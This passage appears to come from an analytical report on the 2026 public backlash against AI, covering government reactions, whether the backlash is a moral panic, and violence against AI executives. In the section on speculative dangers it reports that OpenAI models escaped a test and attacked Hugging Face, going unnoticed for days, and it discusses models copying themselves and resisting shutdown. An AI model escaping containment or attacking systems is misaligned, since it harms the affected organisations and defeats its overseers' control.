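President Trump made the broadest claim, writing on 14 September 2026 that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In another post, quoted by Klippenstein, he said the outburst was happening only because the United States was leading every other country. Five days later he wrote that the government would be looking for "BAD" and could use the existing criminal and civil justice system to do so.

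Trump offered no evidence that China had organised anything, and saying that a rival is happy about a protest is a much weaker claim than saying that it started one. The Associated Press reported that his posts were a response to calls for more government oversight from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who are unlikely to be part of a Chinese plot because they run companies that China is trying to overtake.

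Two days after the first posts, the Justice Department issued a notice about unregistered foreign agents, which the law firm Wiley quotes at length in its alert, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. The notice covers two laws, which the department said apply when someone in the United States acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". It said their purpose is to stop foreign governments from "using undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding, or other deceptive activities" to influence public debate illegally. According to Wiley, the department also recognised the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

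The notice does not mention AI or data centres. Klippenstein, an independent journalist, made the connection a week later, writing that the administration had "declared war on protestors and opponents of AI". He acknowledges that the notice identifies no particular protests, and his argument relies mainly on its timing. The timing is suggestive, since Trump had just threatened the same critics and Cotton had asked in June for cases under one of the same laws. But other people thought the notice was aimed at a different target.

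Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) reproduces a statement by The People's Forum, a left-wing New York group that Singham has funded. The group saw the notice as a threat to people protesting the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba. It had reason to, because House Republicans had recently subpoenaed it and someone at a congressional hearing had called its director a Cuban agent. Both readings are guesses about what officials intended, and the department may have had one group in mind, several or none.

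Some of the fear comes from a phrase that The People's Forum quotes, about activity "furthering the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power". Klippenstein writes as if anyone who furthers such goals in public has to notify the government, but the laws are narrower than that:

| | Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent acts for | A foreign government, party, company or individual | A foreign government or official |
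| What makes someone an agent | Acting at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control | Agreeing to operate under its direction or control |
| What the agent must do | Register and disclose the relationship and activities | Notify the attorney general |
| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Ten years |

The Department of Justice describes FARA, which dates from 1938, as a way for the public to evaluate what agents do in light of whom they work for. That aim is sound and close to what good faith requires of everyone, which is to reveal any interest that would affect how much others trust them. A campaign group that Beijing pays to publish articles and a lobbyist for a foreign chipmaker should both have to disclose whom they work for.

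The notice may still discourage people whom the law doesn't cover. "Request" is vague, and someone with relatives abroad or a foreign grant might decide that attending a protest isn't worth a lawyer's fee. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, but Wiley thinks the notice may signal more enforcement. The department could reduce the fear without hampering its investigations by stating clearly that holding the same opinion as a foreign government does not make anyone its agent. A woman who opposes a data centre because it keeps her awake, and who has never dealt with a foreign official, has nothing to register, even if her opposition pleases the Chinese government.

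## Whether the backlash is a moral panic

A critic can be sincere, well informed and free of hidden backers and still be far more alarmed than the facts justify. Sociologists call such alarm a moral panic when it spreads through the public and focuses on a supposed threat to society. Both people who support AI companies and people who dislike them have called the backlash a moral panic, and two critics of the industry make the most developed argument for this view.

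### What makes alarm a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the outrage in Britain over the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose scuffles at seaside resorts in 1964 became national news. In the typical sequence he described, the media present some group or condition, in stereotyped form, as a threat to society's values. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Then the alarm fades, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

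Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five criteria for a moral panic, which Garland (2008) summarises in *On the concept of moral panic*. The backlash against AI meets some of them better than others.

| Criterion | Meaning | The AI backlash in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Some conduct makes people anxious | Met |
| Hostility | People see those responsible as a threat to society | Partly met: 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
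| Consensus | Most people agree that the threat is serious | Partly met: 64% think AI is developing too fast, but critics disagree about what the threat is |
| Disproportion | The alarm exceeds what a realistic appraisal would support | Disputed |
| Volatility | The alarm erupts suddenly and may soon fade | Doubtful: Pew's surveys show worry growing since 2021 |

The companies are also unusual folk devils. Cohen wrote in a 2002 introduction that a panic needs "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power". He thought the British police were too powerful to become such a target, even after an official inquiry found institutional racism in their handling of a black teenager's murder. A frontier lab is not a soft target either, since it has a large legal department and allies who can pay for a nine-figure advertising campaign.

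A town's residents would also show concern, hostility and consensus if a factory really had poisoned their water. Anyone who calls the backlash a moral panic therefore has to show that the reaction is out of proportion to the harm, using an estimate of the harm that doesn't depend on how alarmed people are.

### How to tell whether alarm is out of proportion

Such an estimate is sometimes easy to get. Cohen imagines a country where about 200 people a year gain asylum through false claims. A newspaper that describes this country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is plainly exaggerating.

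*Moral panics and disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) applies the same reasoning to LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drugs commission called the drug more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year *Science* published a weak study that linked LSD to chromosome damage, and the press gave it far more attention than the detailed refutation that followed in 1971. Alcohol, which does harm fetuses, caused much less outcry. Goode lists other clues to a panic, such as false horror stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "plague". None of these clues is conclusive, because people also tell false stories and use strong language about real dangers.

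Some scholars, including Slačálek in *Morální panika a její kritici*, conclude that nobody can judge scientifically whether a reaction is proportionate. Garland takes a more moderate view. He argues that researchers can measure damage and sometimes risk, but not how wrong something is. He describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about exaggerated fears, set out to show that the alarm about child pornography on the internet was also exaggerated. Jenkins found that there was a lot of it, and ended up trying to raise public concern. His experience is a good reason to look at the evidence before calling a reaction a moral panic.

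Some complaints about AI have better evidence than others. The original water figure in *Empire of AI* was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, so alarm based on it was out of proportion. Residents of eastern states who blame data centres for higher electricity costs can cite the independent monitor of their grid. The same person may make both complaints at a town meeting, and a fair official would accept the one about electricity and correct the one about water.

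The hunt for writers who secretly use AI is the part of the backlash that most resembles a classic moral panic. The accusers express moral disgust, their evidence is often poor, and the people they accuse have little power to respond. Luccioni and LaCroix report that authors have lost book deals, places on prize lists and even jobs on suspicion alone. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and early research found that detection software was biased against non-native speakers.

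It is harder to judge whether fear of extinction is a moral panic, because it is mainly fear of a physical danger. Garland distinguishes moral panics from reactions to hazards such as nuclear accidents, though he warns against drawing the line too sharply. If the fear is mistaken, it may be more like a wrong forecast of an epidemic than like the outrage over the Mods and Rockers.

A rough comparison with road deaths shows how low the probability would have to be for the fear to be excessive. Road accidents kill about 12 million people a decade, and few people call concern about road safety a panic. A 0.15% chance that AI kills all eight billion people within a decade would give the same expected number of deaths. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 60 times as high. Someone who thinks the fear is disproportionate should therefore have a reason, beyond uncertainty, to put the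 chance well below 0.15%. But nobody can measure such a small probability, and multiplying a guess by eight billion can make almost any fear look reasonable. The calculation therefore can't prove that the alarm is justified, but it does show that a fear can be speculative without being exaggerated.

People can also react too little. Cohen later studied denial and distinguished people who say nothing happened from people who admit that something did but reinterpret it or explain why it wasn't so bad. A company that calls its critics hysterical without offering its own estimate of the danger may be in denial.

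### Why past technology panics are a reason for suspicion

The best general reason to suspect a panic is that people have so often panicked about technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans owned 44 million radios in 1940, up from 1.5 million in 1923. Parents had already worried in much the same way about novels, and later worried about comic books, television, video games and smartphones.

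Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads and people worry about it, especially for their children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they repeat the basic questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. Before they have useful results, a newer technology appears and everyone moves on to that. On this account, the worry often ends without anyone showing that it was unfounded.

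ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American think tank, introduced Orben's work with a remark about "generations of fear mongers". Orben herself, however, thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a seriously harmful technology. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has usually come to depend on it and can change it only slowly and at great cost. Waiting for conclusive evidence of harm may therefore mean acting too late.

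According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in 2025 that technology companies obstruct researchers' access to data and then use the lack of evidence to resist regulation. They proposed that when a company does this, governments should need less evidence before they start testing remedies. If they are right about the companies' behaviour, the lack of proven harm is a weak defence for a company that holds the relevant data.

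Orben's examples mostly concern children's leisure, so they give more reason to doubt alarm about teenagers using chatbots than complaints about data centre noise. The heads of several AI companies have also said something to the effect that their own products might destroy humanity, and radio manufacturers gave no such warning.

### The argument that protest against "AI" helps the companies

That difference is central to the argument of Luccioni and LaCroix. Sasha Luccioni studies AI's effect on the environment and Travis LaCroix is a philosopher at Durham University. They think the alarm is a moral panic turned upside down, because powerful people in the industry encourage it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

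1. "AI" does not refer to any single thing. People use the word for chatbots, for software that detects cancer, for data centres and for imaginary superintelligent machines.
2. Protesters who attack "AI" as if it were one thing make it sound like an agent with a will of its own. This hides the people who decide what to build and sell.
3. Company leaders spread the alarm themselves, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and so very valuable.
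4. Protest against "AI" therefore strengthens the companies and draws attention away from the harm they do now.

Luccioni and LaCroix do not want people to stop protesting. They describe moratoria on data centres, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct responses to real conflicts over energy, work and property, and call the anxieties behind the panic "genuine and justified". The residents of Peculiar, who opposed a specific building on a specific site, did more or less what Luccioni and LaCroix recommend. The two object that much of the anger has the wrong target. Cohen notes that scholars have often used "moral panic" to mean misplaced as well as excessive concern.

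### One word for many things

The first premise is right, and critics can use it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for studying the climate are usually far smaller than the language models that need the new data centres. Huang's argument works only if the term "AI" covers both kinds of program.

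Critics of the AI industry also sometimes confuse their targets. Someone wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a Montréal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is himself a critic of the frontier labs.

But Luccioni and LaCroix go too far in saying that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the word has no single meaning. Legislators can define their terms. New York's pause covers data centres above a certain size, and PauseAI's proposed treaty would apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation. Such definitions go out of date, as Luccioni and LaCroix point out about an American order of 2023, but legislators can revise them. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves praise the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, because governments kept amending it as the science developed.

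The second premise describes a real danger. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could talk about rogue agents instead of asking why the company's security had failed. Luccioni and LaCroix think ordinary negligence and product safety law should apply to such cases, and that seems right.

People who fear what AI systems might do haven't necessarily forgotten who makes them. Members of Stop AI sit outside OpenAI's doors, and the hunger strikers in London addressed their demand to Demis Hassabis by name. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they didn't want to happen, and should take more care because the dog is unpredictable. Safety-motivated critics say much the same about AI companies.

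### Speculative dangers and the models of 2026

Luccioni and LaCroix contrast the documented harms of existing systems with worry about whether "a hypothetical future AI system might elude human control". That contrast was clearer a few years ago, before existing models attacked Hugging Face. The attack was a failure of corporate security, as Luccioni and LaCroix say, but the software also did something its makers had not intended and did not notice for several days. Automated hacking is therefore already possible, which matters as much to someone who fears criminals as to someone who fears superintelligence.

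Some of the evidence Luccioni and LaCroix use against the companies' claims is old for this field. They cite an experiment from early 2025 in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with them. The result was a fair reason to doubt the advertising of the time, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, one of which has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

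The step from the July attack to human extinction is still speculative. A model that can break into a network can't necessarily keep control of it, copy itself elsewhere or defeat people trying to stop it. But the alarm is now partly about existing systems, so critics of the alarm need to explain why present failures won't become more serious as models improve.

### Whether alarm sells AI

Sellers sometimes want a panic. Garland describes research by Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton on record producers in the Acid House scene, who tried hard to provoke outrage about the drug ecstasy because it gave their music free publicity. An AI executive might similarly hope that investors will take warnings about AI's dangers as a sign that it is powerful.

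But this could explain the alarm only if the alarm brought in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that it does. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk has an interest in this conclusion because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the point about ChatGPT is still sensible.

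The fear is also older than the companies, so executives did not invent it to sell chatbots, though they may have made use of it. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could improve itself might quickly surpass people, and Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

If warnings about the dangers of AI are a form of advertising, they have also done the companies some harm. Three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban what some of those companies want to build. Not all of that distrust comes from talk of extinction, and warnings that put off voters may still impress investors. But companies in other industries have usually thought that danger was bad for business. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben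 and Matias compare technology firms with oil and chemical companies that used the slow pace of science to avoid responsibility for harm.

The marketing explanation is least plausible for people who gain nothing from sales. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. The explanation is more plausible for an executive who warns of catastrophe in the same month that he asks for money to build a larger model. Even then, it matters more whether his company acts as if the warning were true. If it keeps racing, either he doesn't believe what he says or he is taking a risk that he calls unacceptable.

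### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The claim about distraction has had distinguished supporters. In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from more important things.

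Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim with three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

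Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to measure it | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
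| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that the result could easily be due to chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

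The drop of 0.42 in the May experiment is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not appear again in June. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so they are consistent with a drop of about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but not with one of 0.4. The experiments differed in method, since participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind and those in June rated them all. Still, any effect on how seriously people take present harms is probably small.

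These experiments provide less evidence about the effects of a longer campaign. Participants read five headlines once, which differs from hearing about extinction every week for a year. They were also members of an online panel, and the ratings in the table don't measure how they would use limited time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislator may worry about biased hiring software as much as before and still use the committee's limited time to discuss superintelligence.

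### The dispute between ethics and safety critics

Safety-motivated critics usually reply that the two sets of concerns support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the point in its title. An inspector with the right to see a company's internal tests could look for both racial bias and dangerous hacking skills. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make catastrophe more likely. For example, a public that can no longer tell real news from fake might respond badly to a pandemic.

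Campaigners also have little evidence that attention to extinction has distracted the public from other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when people heard about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the resignations of autumn 2026, which brought extinction far more attention.

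Critics in the ethics tradition can accept all this and still object, because their complaint was never only about ordinary readers' worries. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as biased data and the loss of privacy. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of catastrophe turns political questions into engineering ones. If the main problem is how to control a superintelligent machine, governments will consult the people who build such machines without asking warehouse workers who should gain from automation.

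This rejoinder is strongest where resources are fixed. A regulator with ten investigators can't assign all of them to both problems, and a philanthropist who funds research on superintelligence can't spend the same dollar on helping tenants wrongly rejected by an algorithm. The two problems can also need different remedies. An audit that looks only for catastrophic risks in the largest models would miss a small, badly made program that decides who gets a job interview.

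The argument from distraction is weaker as a general account of politics in 2026. Coxon's warning about extinction reached an enormous audience in September, and in November voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres. Fear of extinction didn't prevent people from organising over noise, water and bills, though nobody knows whether they would have achieved more without it. The argument also applies to those who use it, because a council that spends time on a mistaken claim about water has less time for the generators.

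Researchers could settle much of this by counting the hearings, grants and investigations that dealt with bias, surveillance and working conditions before and after extinction became a major subject. They could also check whether the total grew or only the shares shifted. A fall in the number devoted to present harms would support the ethics critics more directly than any survey of newspaper readers could.

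## Whether critics are responsible for violence

Some people argue that alarm about AI leads to violence and that the critics who spread it share the blame. They can cite several incidents since November 2025.

### The attacks and the case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Around 5 a.m. a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene.

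In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) told a federal court that video from the two places appeared to show the same man. Villalobos also described a document that police found on the suspect. In the first part, the suspect wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He added that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction".

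Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under US law. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder and several counts of arson and attempted arson, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026).

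Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported. A judge ordered him to stay in custody until trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. At a hearing in July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, but she was not asking for that yet. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

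The police have also looked for an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call is a reason to question her, but it is weak evidence of a plot.

| Date | What happened | Known grievance | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
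| November 2025 | Stop AI expelled a co-founder and told police he might be a danger to AI companies' staff | The building of superintelligence | Whether he planned an attack |
| 6 April 2026 | Thirteen bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre | A note read "No Data Centers" | Whether the note gives the whole motive |
| 10 April 2026 | The firebomb at Altman's home | Extinction, according to the document | The accused man's state of mind, and whether he had help |
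| 12 April 2026 | Shots near Altman's home | None | What the target was |

In the Stop AI case, a co-founder allegedly assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also said things that suggested he no longer believed in nonviolence. The group blocked his access to the money, expelled him and warned the police. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices for a time, but the case involved no attack on a company.

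Four incidents with three or four different causes are not much to generalise from. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. That is a sensible way to make up for a short record, but the comparison can mislead if it leaves out the many angry movements that didn't turn to terrorism. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks don't establish a unified movement. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* agrees, and adds that nobody should treat them as proof that all anti-AI sentiment is dangerous. Both publications still take the threat seriously, and they are right to, because one person with a gun can carry out an attack without a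 movement.

### Whether warnings cause violence

A week after the firebomb, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that he criticised two extremes, those who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beach house and the "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity.

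Lehane stopped short of blaming doomers for the attack. The stronger version of his argument is that people who warn that a company is about to kill everyone share the blame if it is attacked, because they can foresee that those who hear the warning may see an attack as self-defence.

Warnings about AI probably influenced Moreno-Gama's choice of target, if he wrote the document that police found on him. The document used the language of extinction, and reporters found that he had belonged to a public chat server run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack and said he had no role in the group. It is much harder to know whether the warnings made him violent. A man in a psychosis may attach his fear to whatever people around him are afraid of, and in another decade he might have written about nuclear weapons or the government. The answer makes no difference to Altman's safety, but it matters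 for judging whether quieter critics would reduce violence or only redirect it at other people.

Belief in the danger is not enough to make people violent. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters said extinction was likely, which would amount to more than 40 million Americans. Police have accused one person of trying to kill an AI executive over that danger. Still, a message that leads even one listener in 40 million to violence has contributed to an attack.

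The Indianapolis shooting doesn't fit the argument, because the note was about data centres, and people can be furious about a zoning vote without believing in superintelligence. If frightening talk about extinction is to blame for the firebomb, then by the same reasoning complaints about electricity bills are to blame for the shooting. Few people would accept that a resident who spoke at a council meeting was partly responsible for it.

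Some researchers put more weight on what the industry does and says. Talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation, according to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026). *Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI is creating conditions that have historically preceded political violence, partly by reordering labour markets. These explanations are as hard to test as Lehane's, but they apply to a wider range of cases, including people who have had no contact with doomers but resent being told repeatedly that AI will take their jobs and that voting can't prevent it.

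Lehane seems to accept part of this. Angelo's article opens with predictions by Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that AI will soon do much of what office staff do, and Lehane proposed that companies explain better why AI would be good for people. Better explanations may calm some people but won't help much if the predictions are true.

### What a sincere believer should conclude

The charge also rests on the argument that anyone who really thinks a company is about to kill eight billion people must think almost anything is justified to stop it. On this view, a critic who issues the warning but rejects violence is either insincere or hasn't thought it through. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama contains a similar argument. Its author wrote that committing the crime himself would show he was "fully sincere".

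To conclude that violence is justified, someone who believes a warning about AI would also have to think that an attack would reduce the danger, that nothing peaceful would work as well, and that they were entitled to kill people based on their own forecast.

Safety-motivated critics have good reasons to reject the idea that violence would help their cause. If competition keeps the companies racing, as they argue, killing one executive would achieve very little. His colleagues and rivals would carry on, probably with tighter security and more public sympathy. The critics want a treaty or a law, which requires persuading governments, and governments don't like to be seen giving in to violence.

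The reply that violence would not work is correct as far as anyone can tell, but it is incomplete because it depends on the facts. It gives no reason for restraint to someone who is convinced that a particular attack would work. Critics therefore need to say that violence is wrong as well as useless, and it helps to say that it is wrong first. They can also point out how uncertain the forecasts are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should think that an assassin would most likely be killing a person to prevent something that would not have happened. And a society that allowed people to kill on the basis of private forecasts would be dangerous for everyone, including the critics, since some people believe that slowing AI will lead to millions of deaths.

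It is also quite normal to fear a catastrophe and remain peaceful. Many campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s thought that a nuclear war could end civilisation, and they marched, wrote pamphlets and sat down in the road. Few people took their nonviolence as evidence that they were insincere.

The hardest case for the critics is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, in which he argued that governments should agree to halt large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement as a last resort, and he has repeatedly said that individuals should not attack anyone. A government enforcing a treaty is very different from a man with a firebomb, and most readers can see that. Still, a writer who brings up airstrikes should expect some readers to remember only the airstrikes,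 so it is fair to ask him to keep repeating the distinction, even if he would rather not.

### When a speaker shares the blame

People who study extremism sometimes use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes an attack likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out or when. A warning about extinction might have that effect if its audience is large enough, so the critics can't say that violence was unforeseeable, especially after April 2026.

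Foreseeability is too broad a test of responsibility, though. A journalist who reports that a factory is poisoning a river, or a doctor who reveals that a drug company hid deaths in a trial, can foresee that somebody may threaten the people in charge. If a foreseeable attack were enough to make the speaker share the blame, nobody could safely accuse a powerful organisation of doing something lethal, and the most important accusations would be the first to disappear. People need to hear warnings that are true or backed by serious evidence so that they can protect themselves.

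The companies' leaders have relied on this principle too. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings made the speaker partly responsible for violence, Altman would be partly responsible for the attack on his own home, which is absurd.

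Saying that a technology is dangerous is different from saying that a particular man is about to kill your children with it. This difference suggests a better test of blame than how frightening a warning is. A speaker deserves more blame if he treats named people as enemies who have put themselves beyond the law, publishes their home addresses, claims a certainty he doesn't have, or jokes about an attack after it happens. Angelo quotes social media comments that celebrated the firebombing, including one that called it "good news". By this test, the people who wrote those comments bear some responsibility, but a researcher who publishes an estimate of 10% and explains how he reached it does not.

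Critics also point out that their organisations forbid violence. A rule alone is weak evidence, since a group can ban violence publicly and tolerate it privately. Stop AI provided stronger evidence in November 2025, when it told the police, and in effect the newspapers, that one of its own founders might be dangerous, even though doing so harmed the group. Its example also shows that a group can break the law by blocking a door and still firmly oppose hurting people.

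### Advocacy, incitement and threats in US law

American law protects much speech that advocates violence. The main case is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. Under that ruling, the government may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

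*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is closer to the charge against AI's critics, because it concerned liability for the consequences of speech. Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants, and Charles Evers, a leader of the boycott, warned that people who broke it would have their necks broken. There was some violence, and the merchants sued. The court held that Evers's speeches did not make him liable for the violence. Most of the violence it examined had come weeks or months after he spoke, and the court said the case would have been different if his words had immediately led to violence.

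Threats are a separate category, and the threatened violence doesn't have to be imminent. A threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit violence against someone. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew people might well take his words as a threat and said them anyway. Exaggeration doesn't count as a threat. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man told a rally that if the army ever gave him a rifle, the first person he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The court called this crude political hyperbole.

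| What someone does | Probable position in US law |
|---|---|
| Writes that a company will kill everyone unless somebody stops it | Protected opinion |
| Writes that sabotage of data centres would be morally justified | Protected advocacy, unless it is intended and likely to cause imminent crime |
| Urges an angry crowd outside an office to break in and set fire to it now | Incitement |
| Writes to an executive that he will not live to see the summer | A threat, if the writer was at least reckless about how it would sound |
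| Asks a particular person to commit a particular attack | Solicitation, a crime even if nothing happens |

Lists of names and addresses are harder to classify. In 2002 a federal appeals court that covers California ruled, six to five, that "wanted"-style posters naming abortion doctors were threats, though they contained no explicit threat. Doctors named on earlier posters had been murdered, and the people who made the new ones knew it. The document in Moreno-Gama's case allegedly combined addresses with a call to kill. Neither PauseAI nor the Future of Life Institute has published anything close to that. Prosecutors charged him mainly for what he allegedly did with a firebomb and a chair, rather than for the document.

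Under these rules, almost no public warning about extinction comes close to incitement. A particular warning may still be irresponsible, since the law also protects much speech that is cruel or stupid. But a company that wants its critics to speak more carefully has to persuade them, because it can rarely use the law to stop them.

### How extreme tactics affect a movement's support

Experiments on other movements suggest that extreme tactics reduce public support, which gives critics of the AI industry a reason not to welcome violence, even secretly. "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on protests by movements for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump, among others. Some participants learned of moderate protests and others of more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.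 In all six experiments people supported the movement less when its protest was extreme, and in five they also became less favourable to its cause. The effect hardly depended on their prior views on the issue. People saw the extreme protests as immoral and felt less in common with the protesters.

The dilemma in the title is that extreme protests also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Newspapers are much more likely to cover a hunger strike or a blockade than a well-argued leaflet.

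Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg then studied how an extreme group affects support for its more moderate allies. In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, participants judged a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also learned about a radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but people supported it more when they could compare it with a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence. Radical demands did not have this effect.

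So the same firebomb could discredit whoever threw it and make PauseAI look more reasonable. Even a cynical moderate tempted by the second result has reasons to doubt that keeping quiet about other people's crimes would work. The participants could easily tell the two groups apart because the researchers described them separately, but in real life the distinction gets lost. Fortune (2026), for example, introduced the accused man as an "AI doomer", a label people also apply to Geoffrey Hinton. The experiments also measured what people said just after reading a short text, and an attempt to murder a man in his home may disgust them in a way that a description of vandalism doesn't.

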